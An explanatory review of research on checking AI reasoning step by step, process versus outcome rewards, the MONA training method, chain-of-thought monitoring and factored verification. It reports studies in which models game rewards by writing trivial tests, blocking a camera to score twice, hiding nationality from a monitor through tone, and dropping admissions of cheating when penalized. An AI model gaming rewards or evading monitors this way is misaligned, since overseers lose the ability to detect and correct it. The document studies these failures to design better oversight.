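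The test set contained 21 research-level proofs, mostly written by AI systems, of problems from First Proof's first batch. Sun compared the agent with three simpler methods and ran each of them three times, so some of the averages below are fractions. For an invalid proof, a method also had to locate the fault.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Total correct (of 21) |
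|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reads the whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4 reads the whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4 judges one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Step-level agent (also Codex 5.4) | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Plain sentence-by-sentence reading made as many mistakes in total as the agent, with one more missed error and one fewer false alarm. Reading in smaller pieces therefore accounts for the whole improvement in the total. The three-part record only replaced one missed error with one false alarm, which still helps a user who cares most about keeping bad proofs out.

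Two unstated conventions explain the agent's three false alarms. The first, a property of a group that specialists take for granted, affected one proof, which passed once Sun supplied a reference solution and the original conditions of the problem. The second affected two proofs of the same problem, which involves a positive semi-definite matrix. Both proofs invert the matrix's diagonal entries. The definition allows those entries to be zero, but experts assume they are positive because in practice they are.

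Another result weakens the case for the step-level method. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly after a single request to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps", without splitting the proofs into steps. Sun doubts that this shows a single request works better, because the First Proof problems, solutions and expert comments were all on the internet. Gemini may have been trained on them, and it may have recognized the right answers without following the arguments.

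This worry is reasonable, but it also applies to GPT-5.4 and Codex, which could have learned from the same pages in training. Sun discarded any completed run whose logs showed contact with First Proof material, but the logs don't show what a model learned in training. The wording may also have affected the results, since asking for flaws is different from asking whether a proof is correct. Unpublished proofs would be a fairer test. Without such a test, the results on these 21 proofs don't establish that checking step by step works better than asking a well-worded question about the whole proof.

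### Turning single steps into formal statements

A stricter way to make premises explicit is to translate each step into a formal language and have a kernel check it. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) did this with the worked solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis, the branch that includes calculus, and produced 26,116 small theorems, or "gaps", in Lean. Each gap lists the facts available at one point in a solution and the statement to prove next, with the results of earlier steps taken as given. Steps in analysis often depend on unstated conditions, such as that a divisor isn't zero.

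On a sample of 280 gaps, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each proved 87.86% within eight attempts. They proved 13.93% and 21.43%, respectively, of the full exercises those gaps came from. Full exercises are harder partly because the model has to find the intermediate statements itself. Since two models with the same score on single steps differed considerably on full exercises, a score on steps is a poor guide to the ability to put a proof together.

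By these figures, a checker that passed a step only when a model could prove it formally would raise a false alarm on about 12% of sound steps, since every gap in the set is true and Lean has accepted a proof of it. The average solution has 8.66 gaps, so if the failures were independent, the checker would reject about two-thirds of correct solutions.

It would rarely accept a false step, provided the formal statement matched what the author wrote. Xie and colleagues don't test that condition, because their task starts from statements that are already formal. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) tested it in *LeanSide* with students in an undergraduate linear algebra course. Their system divides a student's written proof into its smallest assertions, turns each one into a Lean lemma and tries to prove it. If it proves every lemma, a separate stage tries to prove the theorem from the lemmas.

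That last stage is necessary. Of the 137 proofs students submitted in 23 study sessions, 24 contained only correct steps but did not reach the conclusion.

Experts then compared the students' steps with the Lean versions. The system had changed the meaning of 18 of the 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of the 117 wrong ones (about 19%), so translation was less reliable on the wrong steps, which are the ones a checker is meant to catch. In a typical case, a student left out a transpose (the operation that swaps a matrix's rows and columns) and so multiplied two matrices whose sizes don't fit. Lean can't express such a product, so the language model kept revising the statement until Lean accepted it, which corrected the student's mistake despite instructions to preserve mistakes. The kernel then approved a step that the student hadn't written.

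When the translation was faithful, only one wrong step got through, because the system had misclassified it as a restatement of a known fact and never checked it. False alarms were more common. The system rejected 40 of 1,020 correct steps (about 4%) and reported an error in 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs (20%). Sometimes the prover couldn't find a proof. In other cases, a student had written something like P = UΣV without stating that the letters stood for matrices, and the system treated them as ordinary numbers. As with Sun's agent, any human reader in the field would have supplied the missing premise.

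Guo and colleagues reduced the harm from bad translations by showing students each Lean statement in ordinary language. The students recognized 83% of the unfaithful translations, and in 11 rounds of revision they found their own mistake by noticing that the system's version differed from theirs. But they tended to look first at the steps with error messages, and sometimes overlooked a step that the translation had altered but that had passed the check.

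### Is it the splitting or the stated premises?

The Stanford team came closest to separating the two by removing parts of its method one at a time. It ran these comparisons on the Hard2Verify solutions with GPT-5.4 mini, a small model from March 2026.

| | One call judges the whole solution | One call judges each part |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | The usual method | Fewer false alarms, but it takes about 56 calls to find as many errors as one call on the whole |
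| Text rewritten as modules | Better than the usual method | Best, but only with calibration |

The left-hand column shows that the model judged more accurately when it read a version rewritten with explicit premises, even though it read that version all at once. Some of this gain may come from the extra work of rewriting rather than from the premises themselves.

In the top right-hand cell, each call saw the whole solution but judged only one of its original steps. The number of calls per run was about the same as for the modules, so the difference isn't due to the amount of checking. A likely explanation is that the original steps have no interface. A line that begins with "hence" doesn't list what it follows from, so the model has to work that out for every step. It also has to read the full text each time, which loses the advantage of short checks.

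The team also tried showing the model only the problem and one original step. The model missed more errors and raised more false alarms, partly because Hard2Verify counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and that mistake isn't visible from the step alone.

Checking by modules did badly too when the team removed calibration and let every flag stand. It fell below the usual method, so accepting a proof only if every part passed was worse than not splitting it at all. Besides discarding trivial objections, the calibrating call on Hard2Verify regrades every original step and can add errors that the module checks missed. Its verdict is therefore partly a holistic judgment informed by the module reports.

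The calls on single original steps had no such review, and the team doesn't report how they would have done with one. Splitting alone may therefore achieve more than the top right-hand cell shows. Sun's results also suggest this, since reading sentence by sentence helped there without any rewriting, though on only 21 proofs.

The evidence for stating premises is therefore stronger than the evidence for splitting. Explicit premises helped even when one call read everything. Splitting helped further once the parts stated their premises and a final call checked the flags against the original solution. The comparison covers only one small model and one set of competition problems, so we don't know how much each contributes in general. The full method's advantage did hold for three sizes of GPT-5.4 on 35 of the research papers.

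Rewriting a proof in ordinary language also seems less risky than translating it into Lean. When the Stanford team stopped comparing the modules with the original proof, accuracy fell only slightly and the cost fell by about a quarter. Ordinary language can express a wrong step exactly as the author wrote it, so the model is less likely to correct it.

The Stanford team suggests training models to write in modules from the start, which would make the rewriting unnecessary. The author would then also decide what goes into each module, and the format allows an entire difficult argument to go into one.

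## Does rewarding each step train better models than rewarding the final answer?

Developers can use a verdict on a single step to train the model that wrote the step, as well as to accept or reject the finished output. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a score called a *reward*, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. *Outcome supervision* bases the reward on the final result alone, while *process supervision* bases it on the steps.

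### A right answer from a wrong step

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a model's solution that shows the difference between rewarding each step and rewarding the final answer. The problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model correctly calculated that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied 6 by 2 to get 12, which is the right answer.

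The table sets this beside an invented second attempt, which reasons properly but gets the last multiplication wrong.

| Line | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt: 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | Right | Right |
| "There are 2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | Right | Wrong |
| Answer: 12 | Right | Wrong |
| Second attempt: 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | Wrong | Right |
| There are two days, so 6 × 2 = 14 | Wrong | Wrong |
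| Answer: 14 | Wrong | Wrong |

Outcome supervision labels every line by whether the final answer is correct, so it rewards the nonsense about days and penalizes a sound first line. Over many attempts, the penalty mostly averages out because others that begin with the same line will reach 12, but the nonsense is still rewarded because it keeps leading to the right answer. The process labels follow the rule that Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators, who marked the first major mistake in each solution. Every line before that mistake counts as right, and the line with the mistake and every line after it count as wrong.

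People can't label every attempt during training, so developers train a second model, a *process reward model*, to predict the labels. It takes the problem and the steps so far and outputs a score between 0 and 1. An *outcome reward model* works the same way but learns from labels based on the final answer.

With the labels in the table, the score after the last line already estimates the chance that the whole solution is sound. If each score covers only its own step, the scores have to be combined. Multiplying them treats them as independent probabilities and penalizes longer solutions. If every step scores 0.98, a three-step solution gets 0.94 and a twenty-step one gets 0.67. Taking the lowest score avoids this penalty but rates a solution with one doubtful step the same as one with five equally doubtful steps. The lowest score also shows where to start again. In *A Strong MoE Is All You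 Need for Process Supervision* (2026), the model keeps everything before its lowest-scoring step and rewrites the rest.

Developers can use a reward model to pick the best of many finished solutions, which leaves the solver unchanged, or they can use its scores as the reward in training. A reward model that works well for picking may still work badly for training, because training changes the solver in response to the scores and the solver can learn to exploit their flaws.

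### The early experiments

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They started both methods from the same language model, which had 70 billion parameters. Process supervision trained it to imitate solutions written by people, while outcome supervision trained it on its own solutions that reached the right answer. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. People then checked the steps of 200 solutions with correct final answers for each method.

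| Training | Chosen by | Wrong final answers | Flawed step despite a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
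| Human solutions, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone produced nearly as many right answers as rewarding each step, with far less human labelling, but more of those answers had flawed reasoning. The size of that difference is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. Averaged across the two raters, 19.8% of the right answers from final-answer training had flawed reasoning. That share would be 7.9% if both raters had to see a flaw and 31.7% if one was enough.

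Cleaner reasoning also made it easier to tell which answers to trust. When the model trained on human solutions could skip the 30% of problems where its chosen solution scored lowest, its error rate fell about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%. Skipping the same share cut the error rate of the model trained on final answers about threefold.

Surprisingly, the last two rows show that the outcome reward model, which had learned only from final answers, trained the solver as well as the process reward model, which had learned from step labels. The outcome reward model's scores agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that it learned to recognize sensible steps because that is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may be peculiar to maths, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer.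 The comparison was also uneven, since the process reward model had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, while the outcome reward model learned from 96 solutions to every training problem.

About six months later, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported a much larger test of step labels, using a harder set of problems called MATH. They focused on labelling convincing wrong solutions, which their latest reward model rated highly despite their incorrect final answers. Labelling these teaches the reward model more than labelling obvious failures does. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

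In OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), each reward model picked one of 1,860 solutions per problem. The process reward model picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The gap between the two reward models widened as the number of solutions grew. OpenAI called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. It added that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond maths.

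These numbers come from comparing two ways of choosing among solutions a solver has already written. They show that step labels can produce a better judge of solutions, but they don't show that rewarding each step produces a better solver.

### Labels without people

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to label steps automatically. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a common method in which a model continues the solution from a given step several times. The step's score is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. If six of eight continuations reach it, the step scores 0.75.

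This method needs no annotators but still depends on the final answer. Almost any continuation of "there are 2 days in a day, so 6 × 2 = 12" will reach 12, so this nonsensical step would score close to 1. According to the survey, automatic labels can be less reliable than labels from people or from language models that judge the step directly, but keeping only the labels on which several methods agree helps.

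*A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* labels each step using a stronger model, which contains many subnetworks and routes its work to a few of them at a time. The label is the model's routing confidence at that step. This method needs neither annotators nor a known answer, but a model can be confident about a wrong step.

Process reward models have also done poorly on problems unlike those they were trained on. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that they typically fail on maths harder than GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than general language models simply asked to critique each step. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that finding the first wrong step is still difficult.

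### DeepSeek's two answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that final-answer rewards could greatly improve a model's accuracy in maths. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model called R1-Zero with two rules. One rewarded a correct result, which a program could check by comparing answers or running tests on code. The other rewarded putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. Neither rule measured the quality of the reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME, a school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

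The team had tried process reward models early in the project and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of the project, lists the reasons that the team gave:

- It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A model that scores steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the solver learns to earn high scores without doing what the designers wanted, and retraining the scorer to keep up adds work.

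Only the first two count against process supervision itself. The third applies to any learned grader, and DeepSeek avoided learned outcome graders for reasoning tasks for the same reason. R1-Zero showed that a rule the solver can't easily exploit is a very good reward, and such rules exist for final answers in maths and code. A proof kernel could provide such a rule for steps.

Rules of that kind don't work for proofs written in ordinary language, because there is no final number to compare. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek therefore trained a model to find the faults in a whole proof and grade it. A second check, called *meta-verification*, tests whether the reported faults are real, much as the Stanford team's calibration stage discards bad flags. DeepSeek rewards the proof writer for the quality of its proof and for finding and fixing its own faults before it submits. DeepSeek then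 uses more computation to verify harder proofs, and trains the grader on the resulting labels without human annotators.

This design falls between process and outcome supervision. The reward depends on whether the reasoning is sound, but it is a single score for the whole proof, so nobody has to define a step or decide how to combine step scores. DeepSeek had rejected learned graders for reasoning at the start of the year, but by November it was using one where no simple rule would work, with a second check on the grader.

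### Where the comparison stands in 2026

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared the methods directly by training small language models with five different rewards. Rewarding only the steps gave the highest accuracy, 63.73%. But a mixture of 10% step reward and 90% final-answer reward did worse than every other option, including rewarding only the final answer, so adding a small step reward doesn't always help. The models were small and the test was again GSM8K, so the results don't show what would happen with large models on hard problems.

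*VeriGate* (2026) still warns against using a process reward model as the main reward, because a solver can exploit the reward model's systematic mistakes without reasoning any better. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) raises a concern about final-answer rewards. It examines models that answer science questions correctly by guessing and then checking the guess, when the question calls for a derivation. It conjectures that final-answer rewards encourage this, because a guess that checks out gets the same reward as a derivation and more than giving up. Nobody has yet tested this conjecture with a training experiment.

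The evidence that process supervision trains more capable solvers is much weaker than the evidence that it helps pick the best of several solutions and avoid bad reasoning behind right answers. When a program can check the result, final-answer rewards have produced large gains without step labels, and the 2026 survey presents learned step scores as a supplement to such checks. Step rewards may still be useful for tasks where nobody can check the result, or where a good result might come from a method nobody would approve of.

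### Rewarding only what people can endorse

Those tasks are the basis of the safety argument for process supervision. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made it in *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, a research organization that built tools for reasoning. They point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, although nobody had launched one before, because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. People rely on the process whenever they can't wait for the outcome. For example, a developer who wants a model's help with a thirty-year forecast can't wait thirty years to reward the forecasts that come true.

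The other half of the argument is that rewarding steps discourages gaming. An outcome measure records whether things *seem* good, and a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measure than to do the work. If people instead reward each step because they understand why it helps, a plan to corrupt the measure earns nothing unless its steps also look right to them. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that nudges users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Rewarding total satisfaction encourages this nudging, but rewarding each action on its merits doesn't, because the action's later effects earn no reward.

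Ought acknowledges that competition pushes developers towards end-to-end training, in which a whole system is trained towards one measure. This nearly always improves that measure, but it tends to destroy the separate meaning of the parts. In vision and language, systems trained this way outperformed structured ones. A developer who restricts a system to steps that people understand may therefore lose customers to one who doesn't.

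### MONA, a version for agents

An AI agent takes a series of actions, and each can change the conditions under which people judge the next. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the safety argument into a training method for such agents. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". (*Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision*, a forum post, treats MONA as a newer name for an old idea that the writer Holden Karnofsky credits mainly to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.)

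Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward plus the rewards that follow it, usually counting later ones for less:

reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after, and so on, with γ between 0 and 1.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can encourage an action that earns little by itself if it makes a later reward easier to get. MONA credits an action only with its own reward plus an overseer's approval, which is based on how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to work.

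Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three artificial settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing valid, correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem, and for writing code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but clearly higher on a separate set of good ones. Both methods used the same reward for each step, so rewarding steps was not enough to prevent the cheating. MONA prevented it by not using the second step's reward to train the first step.

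In the second setting, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in that text. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalize.

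The ordinary model had learned to signal nationality through tone. In its summaries, it described a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having "a very low debt-to-income ratio", and an English applicant with the same figures as having "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed.

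An interface between steps can also pass on information that isn't explicit in it. The rewritten application was the only thing passed from one step to the next, and it carried information about nationality without mentioning it.

In the third setting, a simple agent on a grid had to push one block into a hole. The episode ended when a camera detected a block going in, so an agent could obstruct the camera's view and score twice. Agents learned this trick if their planning horizon was long enough, but not if they planned only one step ahead. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, short-sighted agents failed the task more often, but agents with an intermediate horizon still behaved well and didn't use the trick.

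Approval has to be based on predicting a step's effects, not on observing them. Farquhar and colleagues also tried scoring each rewritten loan application by whether a frozen copy of the model made the right decision from it. The coded signals returned, because wording that leaked nationality now earned more approval.

However, an agent trained with MONA can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would probably not have found it. Missing such strategies makes an agent worse at Go, where the reward is accurate, but the reward in the programming task was faulty, so some of the lost score didn't reflect better work. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because developers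 can still mostly detect and correct cheating in them. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that contains a list of the expected test answers.

### Reasoning written for the checker

Rewarding steps teaches a model to write steps that the checker accepts, which may not be good steps. In maths, this might produce a bad argument with a high score. *VeriGate* cites Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) among its sources for this danger. The danger is greater when people also read a model's *chain of thought*, the working it writes before its answer, to see whether it is planning something it shouldn't. If a model writes that it will cheat on a test and then cheats, penalizing that sentence may teach it to leave the sentence out and keep cheating, which removes the monitor's best evidence. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to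 breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics.

OpenAI's policy is therefore to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but it disclosed that automated graders had accidentally read them in some of the training of recent models. OpenAI found the evidence on those incidents fairly reassuring, but still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make chains of thought less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that about 8% of the chains of thought in the training of Anthropic's Mythos model were exposed to the reward, and that the same error affected two earlier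 models before anyone noticed.

R1-Zero's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, which slightly reduced its performance. DeepSeek based the helpfulness reward only on the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but based the harmlessness reward on both the reasoning and the summary.

Supporters of process supervision can reply that the trouble comes from combining a monitor with a reward for outcomes. The loan experiment supports them. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that it *rewarded* mentions of nationality. The ordinary model still left nationality out of its summaries and signalled it through tone. It already tended not to mention nationality, so the penalty had not taught it to hide anything. The reward for the later decision taught it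 to signal nationality through tone, and MONA doesn't use that reward to train the summary step.

This answers only part of the objection. Under MONA, the agent gets no later reward from disguising a step, but it still gets immediate approval for a step that misleads the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves an incentive to manipulate the overseer, and they rely on other methods to deal with it.

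Developers can also have a checker grade every line of a finished proof without seeing the rough work behind it, which leaves the rough work available for monitoring. This grading can give a student or an auditor a correct argument to read, but it can't show that the model reached its answer that way. The rough work is an imperfect record too. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of a model's reasoning may take place inside the network and never appear in the text.

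### What counts as a step outside mathematics?

A written solution in school maths has one step per line. For agents, Farquhar and colleagues end a step wherever the agent receives a reward or a response from its surroundings, such as a reply in a conversation or a web page it requested. They recommend making steps as large as the overseer can judge accurately, but small enough that no single step can do unacceptable harm. For a very capable agent, there may be no step size that meets both conditions.

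Some practical work already comes in steps. *BioPRM* (2026) trains a checker for laboratory protocols, the written instructions for biological experiments. It judges each step, names the type of error, and judges the whole protocol separately rather than accepting it whenever every step passes. Others have built process reward models for scientific and medical reasoning.

Research questions are harder to divide into steps. Ought's example is whether iron supplements would help or harm a particular person. The steps are to clarify the question, search for papers, screen the studies, and summarize the ones that pass. A study passes if it addresses the question, is a randomized trial or a review of such trials, and has an acceptable risk of bias. Two people could check most of this work separately and usually agree. The exceptions are the first and last steps, where someone has to decide what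 the person needs to know and what the remaining studies show together. Rewarding the last step requires judging it against everything before it.

People can measure the power consumption and area of a finished chip layout without knowing how to design one, but rewarding each design decision takes an expert who knows which decisions are good. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding outcomes when there is a reliable and complete measure of the outcome, and rewarding the process otherwise. Open-ended writing often lacks both a reliable measure and agreed steps, which is one reason developers grade it against lists of criteria.

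## Can judges who each see one piece verify the whole?

Process supervision works only if someone can judge each step. A judge of step 12 can usually look back at steps 1 to 11, but if the output is very long, there might not be time for anyone to read all the earlier steps. *Factored cognition* is the hypothesis that people or models can make a hard judgment by combining many small ones, even if no single person or model has the full context.

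Suppose we want to check whether a 900-page report supports its conclusion. One judge sees the conclusion and five findings, and decides whether the conclusion would follow if the findings were right. Five other judges each see one finding and the evidence for it, and that evidence is split among more judges in the same way, down to single pages. If the hypothesis holds, the combined verdict can be about as good as that of someone who read all 900 pages.

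The idea comes from Paul Christiano, who wanted ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too much for any person to follow, and from Ought, which tested it with human participants.

### Judging a film review from fragments

In 2020 Ought published an experiment called *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then assembled support for the claim, whether or not it was true, and a second expert added quotations from the review to undermine it. The result was a *claim tree*, which came in three depths:

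- At depth 0, participants saw only the claim.
- At depth 1, they also saw short quotations for and against it.
- At depth 2, the claim rested on several subclaims, and each subclaim had its own quotations for and against.

Participants never saw the review, and each judgment covered one step of a tree. For the top step of a depth-2 tree, they estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. For a lower step, they estimated how likely one subclaim was to be true given its quotations. Contracts between functions divide the work in the same way, since whoever checks one function assumes that the others meet their contracts.

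At least four people judged each step. Ought passed a step if the estimate at a chosen percentile of their estimates was above a threshold. A claim passed only if every step in its tree passed.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data. It chose them separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. At depth 0, where the participants were only guessing, the fitted rule still scored 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. At depth 2, three other settings that Ought lists scored between 55% and 67%.

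The best setting at depth 2 used the 1st percentile, which in practice lets the most pessimistic participant decide each step. The results were so sensitive to this setting because people disagreed widely about the same step. Ought doesn't claim that depth 2 did better than depth 1. The difference is small, and some judges at depth 2 had more text to read.

Under a more ordinary setting, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. For eight of the nine false claims, the participants overlooked that a key piece of evidence was absent. One claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that he emphasized the film's politics and that he was excited to see the film spread. But he was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could see the gap but could not point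 it out, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and no quotation shows that something is missing.

Another false claim was that a film features high-school activists. The quotations supporting it came from Ebert's review, where he called the characters "kids" and "brats" because they were immature adults. Details throughout the review made this clear, such as one character having finished college, but they were hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal.

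Similarly, six of the twelve false alarms occurred because the evidence for a true claim was indirect or ambiguous. For example, Ebert might show that he liked a film by describing it sympathetically for a whole paragraph, without praising it in any single sentence. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases but hadn't tested this.

Ought lists several other weaknesses. The experts worked for Ought and knew what it hoped to find. They chose claims that suited a depth-2 tree, and the same person wrote the claim and the tree. Some participants judged several steps of one tree, so they knew more than they were supposed to. The instructions also changed slightly during the experiment. The experiment shows that people who see only fragments can catch some bad arguments about a one-page text, but it provides little evidence about whether they could do so for a 900-page text.

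### Checking a summary claim by claim

By 2023 the work had moved to Elicit, the company that grew out of Ought, and language models had replaced the human judges. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) split a summary into claims, had a model estimate the probability that the sources support each one, and multiplied the estimates to get a probability for the whole summary. They call a claim a *hallucination* if the supplied sources don't support it, even if other sources would.

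One of their examples summarizes two papers on whether creatine, a dietary supplement, affects cognition. Here it is in paraphrase, split into claims.

| Sentence | Claim | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The papers suggest that creatine may benefit cognition | Both abstracts |
| 2 | Ling (2009) found that one form of creatine improved performance on several mental tasks | Ling's abstract |
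| 2 | The results need replicating with objective measures of compliance | Ling's abstract, and the information that "the results" are Ling's |
| 3 | Benton (2010) found that creatine improved memory in vegetarians | Benton's abstract |
| 3 | It did not do so in people who eat meat | Benton's abstract, and the information that "it" is creatine and "do so" means improving memory |

To save computation in their main study, George and Stuhlmüller treated each sentence as one claim and showed the checker only the abstracts that the sentence cites. They skipped sentences without a citation. In the creatine summary, this means skipping sentence 1, which answers the question. They expected little harm because almost all sentences in their summaries had citations, but a sentence that draws the papers together is the most likely to lack them.

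The checks that did run caught subtle faults. According to one summary, Propper (2002) found that certain British family doctors got their patients shorter waiting times. The study investigated whether they did, but its abstract gives no result. Someone who knew the subject might miss the error because the finding is plausible.

With GPT-4, the method correctly judged 76.2% of 4,000 test summaries, some of which contained a planted hallucination, compared with 75.5% when GPT-4 reasoned about the whole summary. With the weaker ChatGPT, the method scored 71.2%, compared with 61.2% for the whole-summary method. ChatGPT scored 63.3% when it listed and verified the claims in a single call, so most of the improvement with ChatGPT came from checking each claim in a separate call.

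George and Stuhlmüller then had four models answer 200 real search queries, using eight abstracts for each. They gave the models the critiques of the unsupported sentences and asked them to revise their answers. The models are from 2023, so the numbers are out of date.

| Model | Hallucinations per summary, before → after | Summaries with at least one reported, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.62 → 0.49 | 54% → 42% |
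| GPT-4 | 0.84 → 0.46 | 63% → 40% |
| Claude 2 | 1.55 → 0.95 | 83% → 72% |
| Claude Instant | 1.57 → 1.24 | 87% → 82% |

The middle column is two-thirds of what the checker reported. George and Stuhlmüller inspected about a hundred verdicts and agreed with every "supported" one but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones. The adjustment corrects for false alarms but perhaps not for missed errors, because a person's agreement that a claim is supported is weak evidence that it is. According to Elicit's *Factored Verification*, a post about the study, people at first overlooked more than half of the real hallucinations in a small sample and found them only after reading the model's reasoning.

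The improvement after revision also calls for some caution, because the same kind of checker wrote the critiques and counted the remaining errors. A revision that satisfied the checker without fixing the problem would still count as an improvement.

Splitting did make a difference to the critiques. When GPT-4 criticized its whole summary at once and then revised it, the number of detected hallucinations rose by 37%. Elicit attributes the split version's advantage partly to its rule of leaving a summary unchanged if no claim fails. A model asked to find fault with a whole summary may "correct" true sentences.

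Elicit presents this as factored cognition in practice, and hopes it will let weaker models supervise stronger ones. The study offers some support, since a weak model can answer a narrow question about one sentence and one abstract. But the sources were eight abstracts that one model could easily read in full, so the study didn't test the case where no judge can read everything.

### Answering subquestions separately

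A judge who sees only one piece can't be misled by the rest of the context. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues used this advantage to make a model's written reasoning reflect more accurately how it reached its answer (*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, 2023).

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested an early version of Claude on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. One asks whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. In ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons through the question in one go. In *factored decomposition*, it first writes subquestions, such as how many members each band had. It then answers each in a fresh context, without seeing the original question, and combines the answers. In a version between these two, the model writes the subquestions and answers them in a single context.

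| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Changed its answer when the reasoning contained a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contained a misleading feature | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

The second row tests whether the answer depends on the stated reasoning. With ordinary chain of thought, corrupting the model's reasoning usually didn't change its answer, so the answer can't have depended much on that reasoning. Most of the improvement here came from writing subquestions at all, since the version that did this in a single context already reached 28.7%.

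Separate contexts explain the result in the third row. The misleading features included a user suggesting a wrong answer. When that suggestion is in a model's context, it can bias the model's reasoning without being mentioned, and writing subquestions in the same context didn't prevent this. A model that is asked only how many members Guster had doesn't have the suggestion in its context.

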